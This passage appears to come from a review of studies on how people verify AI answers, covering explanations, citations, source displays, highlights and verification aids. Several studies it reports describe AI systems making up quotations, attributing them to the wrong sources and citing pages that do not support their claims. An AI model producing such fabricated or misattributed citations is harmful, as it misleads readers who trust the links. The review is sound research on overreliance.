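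An explanation can satisfy readers before they look at any evidence. When a wrong answer had sources, adding an explanation raised people's average rating of its justification from 3.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 47% to 26%. People also opened the sources slightly less often, for 22% of these answers instead of 28%.

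However, the drop in clicking can explain only a small part of the gap. People who opened a source were about 13 percentage points more likely to get the question right when Theta was wrong. Even if opening the source caused that whole difference, six fewer openings per 100 answers would reduce the number of errors caught by less than one, and the gap is about four. Perhaps the explanation also affected people who did open a source, because they read the page looking for confirmation of an account they already found convincing.

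Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions seem to help people catch errors, but they appeared in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

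Whether an AI system should leave out explanations depends partly on how often it is right. Suppose people accepted correct and wrong answers at the rates in the table. If the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, they would get more questions right with sources and an explanation than with sources alone. At 90%, they would get 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone. But they would also accept more of the wrong answers with both, which may outweigh the gain when errors are dangerous.

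### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%.

These comparisons don't show that opening a source caused the improvement, because people chose whether to open one. Those who clicked may have been more careful or better informed, and so more likely to answer correctly anyway. Someone who already doubted that so many of the continent's people lived in Brazil would have been more likely both to open a link and to reject the answer. Doubt alone wouldn't explain why people who clicked also did better when Theta was right, but care or knowledge could. To isolate the effect of reading a source, researchers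 would have to assign some people at random to open it.

Kim and colleagues randomized whether an answer had links, so we can be more confident about the effect of offering them. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, links raised accuracy from 19.5% to about 27% when Theta was wrong. People who left the links closed were right 24.2% of the time, so some of the gain came from them. That may be chance, but Kim and colleagues also suggest that sources may have encouraged people to think more slowly and carefully.

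Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. Participants still had to find the relevant part of a web page, understand it, and trust it over Theta. In their comments, 45 people said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. On a seven-point scale, average confidence after a wrong answer from Theta was 4.92 with the answer alone, 5.43 with sources, and 5.61 with sources and an explanation. Part of the increase was justified, because sources helped more people find the right answer. But people who saw sources without an explanation were almost as confident when Theta was wrong (5.43) as when it was right (5.50), even though they were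 much less accurate (32% versus 73%).

### Links as signs of credibility

Some participants judged answers by whether they had links at all. One called missing links "a red flag", and 29 people said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. This habit is risky if an AI system can attach a link to anything.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had no citations, one or five. The citations were either web pages that a Google search had found for the answer or random pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and people had to move the mouse over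 it to see the web address.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. In a statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they don't report a direct test of this increase, which is small enough to be due to chance.

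The lower trust in random citations is puzzling because people moved the mouse over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. In the rest, relevant and random citations looked the same. To account for the whole difference, the people who looked would have had to lower their ratings by almost three points. But when people looked at random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the average for answers with no citations. The difference may therefore have come from which people happened to be in each group. If so, random citations may raise trust about as much as relevant ones when nobody looks at them.

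A much larger experiment supports that interpretation. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was about the same for valid links as for broken or made-up ones.

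People who saw the links clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the links did encourage some examination. But people click for different reasons. In this experiment, people who trusted the AI answers more clicked more, whereas in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who looked at citations tended to trust the answer less. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of checking, as in the MuDoC trial.

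Neither experiment measured whether people accepted more errors because of bad links. If people trusted every answer with a link more, whatever its quality, that would be a shift in response bias. In the heart example, even a link to the leaflet on heart attacks might make the false sentence about the valves more believable.

### How often cited pages support the answer

The risk from bad links depends on how common they are. The newest audits, which cover Google's AI Overviews, give very different figures.

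*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined 7,583 summaries collected from searches for trending topics in March and April 2026. It used an AI model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages its summary cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) were about something the pages didn't mention. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One summary said the Artemis II space mission would orbit the Moon, while a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

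The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), an article from The New York Times, describes an audit by the AI company Oumi. Using 4,326 factual questions, Oumi found that Google's AI summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to 40%. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and didn't reflect what people search for.

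In one of Oumi's examples, a reader could open all three sources linked in Google's summary and still not know whether the summary was wrong. It said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the correct year was 1986. The links led to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,474 usable summaries for health questions in September 2026. Their software found support in the cited pages for only 47.1% of the statements it could check. It was stricter than human judges on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers corrected their estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Another fifth of all the statements in the summaries were factual claims with no citation. In one answer, Google told a parent whose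 child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

The audits' results differ partly because Xu and colleagues counted single claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks support is about 69%. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, which would make that chance lower. The health questions were also longer and more complex than most trending searches, and the researchers used different software to judge support.

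Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several other AI models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of the statements in responses weren't fully supported by their sources. Newer models may do better.

An unsupported statement can still be true, but a reader who opens a cited page that doesn't mention the claim has wasted their time. A link is useful when the page contradicts a false claim, as with Artemis II. A page that repeats the error is the most misleading, because a careful reader will find support for the false claim.

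Such repetition may become more common as AI systems cite pages that AI has written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, reports that a detection tool classified about 16% of the unique cited sources as AI-generated. Detection tools make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But if similar models wrote the answer and the source, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent author.

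In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues also had an AI model grade the summaries against doctors' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Summaries whose sources supported more of their statements were no more accurate. Summaries without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

This suggests that having links is a poor guide to the quality of a health summary. The evidence is weaker for false statements in particular, because 89% of the accuracy points that summaries lost were for omissions. In a separate analysis of shorter questions, better support was associated with slightly higher scores, with a correlation of .06.

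A rule of distrusting answers without links would also lead people to doubt some good advice, which Google gave in some of its uncited summaries on health questions. Its summaries lacked citations more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

### How often people open sources outside the laboratory

People open sources far less often in ordinary searches than in experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They clicked a link in the AI summary in only 1% of their visits to Google pages with a summary. The table compares this figure with the experiments.

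| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, sessions with ChatGPT | Tasks with sources in which the person checked them | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Answers with links for which the person opened at least one | 26% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations in which the person moved the mouse over one | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary in which the person clicked a link in it | 1% |

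Part of the gap comes from the situation. In the sessions with ChatGPT, a researcher was watching and had suggested asking for sources. In the main experiment, people had to answer hard questions and were not allowed to use other evidence. Many everyday searches need no checking, and people who want to check a Google summary can use the ordinary search results on the same page. Users clicked on one of those results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary.

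The 1% figure could also be somewhat too low. Pew Research Center counted clicks only on the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some may have differed from what people saw. But these problems are unlikely to explain most of the gap with the experiments.

People clicked on ordinary results in 15% of visits without an AI summary, almost twice as often as in visits with one. Google tends to show summaries for questions and longer searches, so the difference might have come from the kinds of searches people made. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same browsing records, accounting for the length and form of each search and each person's habits. People were still less likely to click when a summary appeared.

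A newer experiment provides better evidence that the summaries cause this drop. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that they recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 and installed a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries for a random group. When summaries appeared, people clicked on ordinary links to other websites 39.8% less, and searches in which they clicked on nothing rose by 34.5%. People with AI summaries therefore see fewer outside pages that might contradict the summaries, though these figures don't measure how often people opened the sources the summaries cited.

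When people open sources this rarely, even good sources would help them catch few errors. Suppose people see 1,000 wrong summaries and open a cited source for 1% of them, or ten. If opening a source made them 13 percentage points more likely to catch the error, the largest effect that the comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests, they would catch about one extra error. The real number could be higher, because people may be more likely to open a source when they have doubts or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

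Some people may also not open a source because they never see it. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, Google's summary may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more".

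## Where the source appears on the screen

Making sources harder to overlook may get more people to check AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine AI systems in July 2025 and found sources in several places. All nine systems put source links in the text, six also used a sidebar, five put sources below the answer, and two put them above it. Seven showed more detail when the user hovered over a link.

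The researchers then asked 12 students to use all nine systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with that instruction, hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

Mayer's principles suggest placing the source near the claim (spatial contiguity) and marking the parts that matter (signaling). Both reduce the time and effort readers spend finding the evidence, but that doesn't necessarily mean readers will check more often.

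### Eight students and eight layouts

Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, varied both links and pictures in a pilot study at the US National Library of Medicine. They used reliable sources to prepare answers to eight health questions. They also designed eight layouts by combining three choices:

- The references stood between the sentences or after the whole text.
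- The links were plain text or had icons.
- The related pictures formed a horizontal or a vertical bar that users could scroll.

Eight students on summer internships read all eight answers, each in a different layout. After each answer, they chose what to do from a list. With a painful elbow, for example, they could rest it, ask a doctor for advice or request a steroid injection.

The layout had no statistically significant effect on how often students chose the best action. They chose it five times out of eight with the most successful layout, compared with an average of almost four, but this difference could easily be due to chance. That layout was also the students' favourite. It showed the whole answer in one block, with plain text links after it and a horizontal picture bar. Their least favourite layout put references between the sentences.

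The published click counts show no sign that putting links closer to the claims helped. Students clicked 46 links when the references were between sentences and 63 when they came after the text. Icons made little difference, with 53 clicks against 56 for plain text. But one student made 67 of the 109 clicks, so these totals mostly reflect one person's habits. This was also a weak test of spatial contiguity, because readers have to open another page to see the source even when the link is next to the claim.

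Students interacted even less with the pictures. Gayen and colleagues report that only one student scrolled through them, although in their data a second did so for one question. The others may still have looked at the pictures visible without scrolling.

Only three students opened links consistently, and they were the same three who said afterwards that they didn't trust the answers. Each of them chose the best action for five of the eight questions, compared with an average of 3.2 for the other students. If opening links had nothing to do with the scores, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that these three would have the top three scores.

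But opening links may not explain why these three did better. Nobody opened a link for the eighth question, yet all three chose the best action, compared with one of the five who rarely or never opened links. That question accounts for almost half of the three's lead. The three may have been more careful in general. Two of them spent 40 and 49 minutes on the eight questions, while the other five spent between 5 and 14 minutes.

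Every student used every layout, so even with only eight students, the results make it unlikely that any of these layouts gets nearly everyone to open sources. Eight is too few to detect a modest improvement or to estimate how common checking is. If three of eight people in a random sample open links, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The students also had no planted errors to find, so their scores measure how well they chose an action, not how well they caught mistakes.

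### Four ways to display the same sources

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 372 people. Each person used a chatbot to research a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote an essay of at least 50 words. They had to send the chatbot at least four messages and cite at least four sources.

Everyone saw small numbered badges in the chatbot's text wherever it cited a source. Each source also had a card showing its title, website and a snippet of text. He and Liu randomly assigned people to one of four displays, which differed in where the cards appeared. The table gives averages per person.

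| Display | Where the cards appear | Hovers over badges or cards | Sources opened | Time reading opened sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsible list | Above the answer, after a click on "Used Sources" | 24 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | Beside a badge, while the mouse is over it | 23 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer, always visible | 36 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the answer, level with the matching badges | 41 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

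The sidebar is the best test of spatial contiguity because it shows part of the source beside the claim without the reader having to do anything. Its source cards stay level with their badges as the reader scrolls. People hovered over sources most often with this display, but some of those hovers may have been accidental, since the cards are large and always on the screen.

People opened the most sources with the collapsible list, which hid the cards. Perhaps they opened fewer with the other displays because they learned enough from the snippets. If a snippet contains the evidence for a claim, people can check the claim quickly by reading it. But a snippet from the start of a textbook chapter on the heart could look relevant and contain nothing about how the valves open.

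The essays contained about 5.4 citations on average, whichever display people used. People with the hover card opened only 1.2 sources on average, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them. A citation in someone's essay is therefore poor evidence that they checked the source.

He and Liu had an AI model, GPT-5.1, score the essays on six skills: combining sources, judging the strength of evidence, addressing counterarguments, relying on facts, drawing specific conclusions and avoiding logical fallacies. None of these scores measures whether the essay's claims are true, so an essay could score well on combining sources and still repeat a false statement from the chatbot.

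When the chatbot gave few citations, people with the sidebar wrote worse essays than people with the collapsible list. As the number of citations grew, the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the other group's, especially for combining sources and relying on facts. The published coefficients imply that the two groups had equal overall scores at very roughly 20 citations, and the average person saw about 26.

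He and Liu suggest that the sidebar acts as an external working memory. When a conversation contains dozens of citations, the cards stay in view, so people don't have to remember which source supports what. With only a few citations, the sidebar may just divide people's attention.

As the number of citations grew, people who used the hover card scored better on judging the strength of evidence, perhaps because they looked at one source at a time. They also found the task more demanding. After adding a citation, they often went straight back to writing, while people with the sidebar more often looked at other sources next.

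This is only moderate evidence that either display improves reasoning. He and Liu assigned the displays at random but not the number of citations, which depended partly on how much people asked. So the sidebar may help people who ask a lot of questions, rather than help because there are many citations. The researchers also tested many combinations of displays and skills, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance.

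The display had no significant effect on trust. But *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 394 people, in which the sidebar increased participants' agreement with the policy position they were researching, compared with a chatbot that showed no sources. Sources that stay in view may therefore make an answer more persuasive even if few people examine them.

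### Underlines that grade each quotation

When a source appears beside an answer, the reader still has to find the relevant words in it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested a system that helps with this search. They asked 26 creative professionals, such as journalists and documentary makers, to develop story ideas about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents.

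Each person used two versions for 20 minutes each. Both had numbered badges that opened the source documents. In the second version, software also compared every quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the matching passage.

| Average per person | Badges only | With underlines | p-value |
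| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hovers over badges or underlines | 3.5 | 21.4 | <.001 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | .256 |
| Time with sources open | 105 seconds | 192 seconds | .177 |
| Ease of verification (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.4 | .673 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.1 | .036 |

Hovering increased sixfold, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the second version were over underlines, which the first version didn't have. Hovers over badges fell from about 3.5 per person to 1.2. Some of the increase may just be people moving the mouse over something new and colourful.

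The increases in opening and reading sources could be due to chance, though a study of this size could easily miss a real improvement. The number of people who opened at least one source rose from 11 to 17. Visits of less than 30 seconds became significantly more common, as one would expect if the links to exact passages made quick checks possible.

It's unclear whether people checked more, and they didn't find checking significantly easier. But their trust in the system clearly changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how many errors people found.

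The underlines guided attention well. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds, quotations with weaker matches received 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for those with strong matches. The researchers later reviewed all 84 quotations that the software had marked yellow or red, and 79 were wrong. The assistant had made up 37 of them and attributed 36 to the wrong source. The other six were paraphrases presented as quotations.

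Readers who trust these colours leave part of the checking to the software, which may be sensible when the software is this accurate. But a green underline means only that the words closely match the source. The source may be wrong or out of date, or the assistant may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One participant said seeing 100% confidence increased their trust, while another complained that answers about hydrogen were "misleading and not factually correct".

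### Highlights that made errors harder to catch

None of these three experiments measured error detection, but *HoT* (2025) describes a test of highlighting that did. An AI model highlighted the important facts in a question and highlighted them again where its answer used them. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

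| Answers | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 62 seconds | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the averages. Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept answers, and probably a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The highlights may have saved time partly because students examined the answers less carefully.

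If the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, students with highlights would make more correct decisions overall, because they rejected fewer correct answers. But at that level of accuracy, a student could do about as well by accepting every answer.

Signals for checking an answer are more useful when they don't depend on the model that wrote the answer. In this experiment, the same model wrote the answers and chose the highlights. A model that misunderstands a question can highlight the right numbers and then use them in the wrong calculation. The underlines in the storytelling experiment came from a separate comparison with the source, so they could expose the assistant's mistakes.

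### Whether a cheaper check is enough

It can be reasonable not to check sources. A reader who thinks that one in 50 answers is wrong, and that opening a source would reveal half of those errors, would expect to check 100 answers to catch one mistake. At a minute each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. If a better layout cuts each check to ten seconds, it takes about 17 minutes. That is still a lot of time to catch an error about why leaves change colour, but very little to catch one about a drug dose.

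Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh pros and cons in roughly this way, though not always consciously. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

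In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, highlighting the route made no difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted, because following the line was much easier than searching for the exit. They also accepted fewer when the route was easier to check, and when they earned more money for correct answers.

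These experiments show fairly convincingly that the effort of checking matters. But a line through a wall is an unusually clear error, while a reader who opens a source still has to interpret it. The participants had also seen the AI make mistakes during practice, so they had a reason to check its answers.

A better layout can help people a lot if they already intend to check. In *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim in an AI answer, then rewrote the claim from memory. They did this once with a tool that showed supporting and contradicting excerpts beneath the claim, and once with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. An expert who didn't know which tool they had used gave the revisions made with the excerpt tool higher grades for factual correctness (4.1 versus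 3.1 on average). All 15 students selected the view of direct supporting evidence, but only seven selected the view of direct contradictions.

The task can matter more than the display. He and Liu's 2025 experiment used the same four displays but didn't require people to cite sources. People clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with the hover card. In the 2026 experiment, which required four citations and began with a video about using the sources, the averages were 4.5 and 1.2. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but no change of display within either one clearly had a larger effect on clicks than the difference between the experiments.

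People give reasons besides time and effort for whether they check AI answers. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking AI takes too much time. About 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to check. In separate interviews with eight people, participants preferred excerpts tied to specific claims because these took less effort to check, but one said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush.

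Even when checking is easy, most people need a reason to do it, such as doubt about the answer, a serious consequence if it is wrong, or a task that requires them to use the evidence. Doubt may not be enough, though. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used a tool that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from scientific papers and marked the claims that had no support. The participants trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that limited time and the mental effort of the task kept the participants from acting on their doubts.

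## Source passage, whole document or AI explanation

People checking an AI answer need something to compare it with. An AI system could open the whole source document, show a few passages from it, or have a second AI explain whether the answer is right. Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested all three.

### Fifteen facts from three articles

An AI had extracted five answers from each of three popular science articles about animals. The answers covered details such as where the study took place, what threatens the animal and what the researchers recommend. About 30% of them were wrong. The 162 participants, members of the US public, marked each answer with a tick or a cross.

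Each person had one kind of help:

- The first group could open the whole article as a PDF and search it.
- The second saw three passages from the article, which software had retrieved for each fact.
- The third saw a second AI's explanation of why it thought the fact was correct or not.

People in the second and third groups couldn't open the article itself.

| Average per person | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
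| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per fact | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Facts judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the facts (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The times cover only the facts that people judged correctly. At these speeds, checking 100 facts would take 76 minutes with the whole article, 55 with the passages and 42 with the explanation. All the differences in time were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not (p = .08). People were about equally confident in their judgments in all three groups. So anyone who looked only at speed and accuracy would probably choose the explanation.

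People who saw the AI explanation accepted 86.5% of the facts, while a perfect checker would have accepted 70%. They also caught significantly fewer of the wrong facts than either of the other groups.

### How many errors each group caught

We can estimate the detection and false rejection rates from the averages. Suppose people with the whole article check 100 facts, 30 of them wrong. They judge 85.7 correctly and accept 71.5. Both numbers include the correct facts they accept, so the difference, 14.2, is the number of wrong facts they reject minus the number they accept. Since those two numbers add up to 30, people reject 22.1 wrong facts and accept 7.9, a detection rate of 74%.

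The other 63.6 correct judgments must be correct facts that they accept. There are 70 correct facts, so they wrongly reject 6.4, or 9%. The same calculation works for the other groups.

| Help | Errors missed (of 30) | Correct facts rejected (of 70) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole article | 8 | 6 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
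| Three passages | 6 | 11 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 18 | 1 | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Irons and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from group averages and assume that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong. The figures suggest that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept facts and hardly changed how well they distinguished correct facts from wrong ones. Overall accuracy does not show this because most of the facts were correct, so being too accepting lowered people's accuracy only a little.

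The sensitivity of 1.8 is the least certain number in the table, because z changes steeply near 0%. If people with the explanation had wrongly rejected 4% of the correct facts instead of 2%, their sensitivity would be about 1.5. The large shift in response bias would remain, but the explanation would also have made people noticeably worse at checking.

If people saw the AI explanation instead of the whole article, they would miss about ten more errors per 100 facts and wrongly reject five fewer correct facts. That makes sense only if rejecting a correct fact is at least twice as bad as missing a wrong one, or if the time saved is very valuable. If they saw passages instead of the article, they would catch about two more errors but reject about five more correct facts.

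The detection rate may be low because the second AI missed errors rather than because people read its explanation carelessly. The AI gave its own verdict on each fact, so someone who always followed it would catch exactly the errors it caught. The averages don't show whether people trusted a poor checker too much or had no good way to tell when it was wrong. A more accurate second AI could raise the detection rate even if people thought no harder.

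People rated the explanation about as trustworthy as other people rated the article or the passages, yet those given the explanation reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. Irons and colleagues suggest that people noticed how often they were accepting the facts and concluded that this AI was accurate. If so, the explanation could also make people less careful with the next table.

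The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people would open the source. Irons and colleagues excluded an article from a person's results if the person never opened the PDF or, in the other two groups, looked at the supporting material for fewer than four of the five facts. They also excluded articles finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced participants who lost two or more articles. The results therefore show what each kind of help does once people open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one.

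### What a short passage leaves out

The whole article was most useful for complicated facts. Irons and colleagues separated simple facts, such as where a study took place, from those that required combining information, such as a list of threats to the animal or a summary of the main finding. For simple facts, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For complicated facts, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .08 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

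In an exploratory analysis, people given the source passages accepted fewer of the complicated facts than people given the whole article. The researchers speculate that the passages may have supported only part of a list, and that people rejected the list because they couldn't confirm the rest. That would explain why the passages led to the most false rejections.

A reader checking the heart answer, for example, might get a passage that says cords connect the small muscles to the valves but doesn't say what the muscles do. The reader then has to guess, unless they have the whole chapter and can keep reading.

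In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five computer science students checked 100 claims and could say when they didn't have enough evidence. In one version of the experiment, software selected a fixed set of sentences for each claim. In the other, it ranked the sentences by usefulness, and the students could ask for another until they were ready to decide.

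With the fixed set, the students judged 74% of the claims correctly and answered "can't decide" for 23%. When they could ask for more sentences, they judged 94% correctly and were undecided on 5%. They also read fewer sentences per claim, 2.5 instead of 3.9. Only five people took part, and the two versions used different methods to choose the sentences, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The CSIRO participants had no "can't decide" option, so if their passages were often insufficient too, they may have rejected some true claims because they couldn't decide.

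A passage can also mislead when it is read without the surrounding text. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that finds snippets in judges' sentencing remarks from British murder trials. The user reads the snippets and records facts about the case, such as whether the defendant showed remorse. One snippet led the user to record a murder as not premeditated. The full remarks were more ambiguous, because the judge had found too little planning to count against the defendant but too much to count in the defendant's favour.

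Such mistakes were rare, with five in 260 recorded facts. Missing information was a much bigger problem. When each search method could suggest one snippet per question, the user found 56% of the relevant information on average. With up to three suggestions, this rose to 78%, but the time per document also rose, from 102 to 227 seconds. Search methods have improved since 2023, so the share of missing information should be lower now. The person using the tool was also one of its developers and may have been better at it than most people.

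Shorter passages are faster to read but not always easier to check. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four older AI models cite long documents divided into chunks of one to 32 sentences. A separate AI model judged how well the cited chunks supported each statement. The researchers compared citations only when they covered similar amounts of text, so that longer chunks wouldn't score higher just because they included more.

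Citations to single sentences were never the best. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best citations were to chunks of four or eight sentences, about a paragraph. One model did best with four-sentence chunks when it had to connect facts from different places, and with 16-sentence chunks when it summarized government reports. When a statement needed a lot of support, models that had to cite single sentences cited about nine, fewer than 40% of which were relevant, so a reader would have to look up all nine to find the useful ones.

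While judging 200 statements themselves, Wang and colleagues had the impression that they often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, finding the relevant part took most of the effort. They didn't test how well readers check these citations.

Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of support together, though their experiment gave each person only one. A link that opens the whole document at a highlighted passage, as MuDoC's links do, could be as quick to use as a passage alone and still give readers the full text. A reader could check where a study took place from the highlighted sentence and read further to check a list of threats. However, the highlight might make people stop reading too early.

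### Explanations with the evidence beside them

An older experiment had a similar result to CSIRO's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia, half of them false. People who read an explanation from an early version of ChatGPT were right 74% of the time and took about one minute per claim. People who read ten retrieved paragraphs were right 73% of the time but took two and a half minutes.

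The two groups again scored equally overall but made different kinds of mistakes. When ChatGPT's verdict was correct, people with the explanation did better than people with the paragraphs (87% versus 79%). When it was wrong, people with the explanation did much worse (35% versus 54%), and also worse than people who had no help (49%).

Si and colleagues tried having ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, and separately tried showing the paragraphs together with the explanation. Both remedies reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did. With only 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

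*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not increase over-reliance when the evidence was one click away. In the experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict on each. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People could open two evidence documents in the same window, and they chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

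| What people saw with the verdict | Opened all the evidence | Used wrong verdicts | Used correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only how certain the AI was | 83% | 36% | 73% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 39% | 76% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 32% | 71% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts. If we count "do more research" as a rejection, sensitivity is about 1.0 in all three groups, but this is generous because someone might ask for more research without thinking the verdict is wrong.

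The explanations reduced how much people looked at the evidence. Perhaps they saved people some reading without affecting their decisions, because the explanations quoted or summarized the same documents. People could also compare the explanations with the documents, and one participant reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw the explanation had nothing to compare it with.

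Participants opened the evidence unusually often. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This was probably partly because the evidence was convenient to open and partly because the whole task was to judge an AI. In early sessions, people focused so much on the evidence that they neglected the AI's verdict and explanation, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a five-minute limit for each claim.

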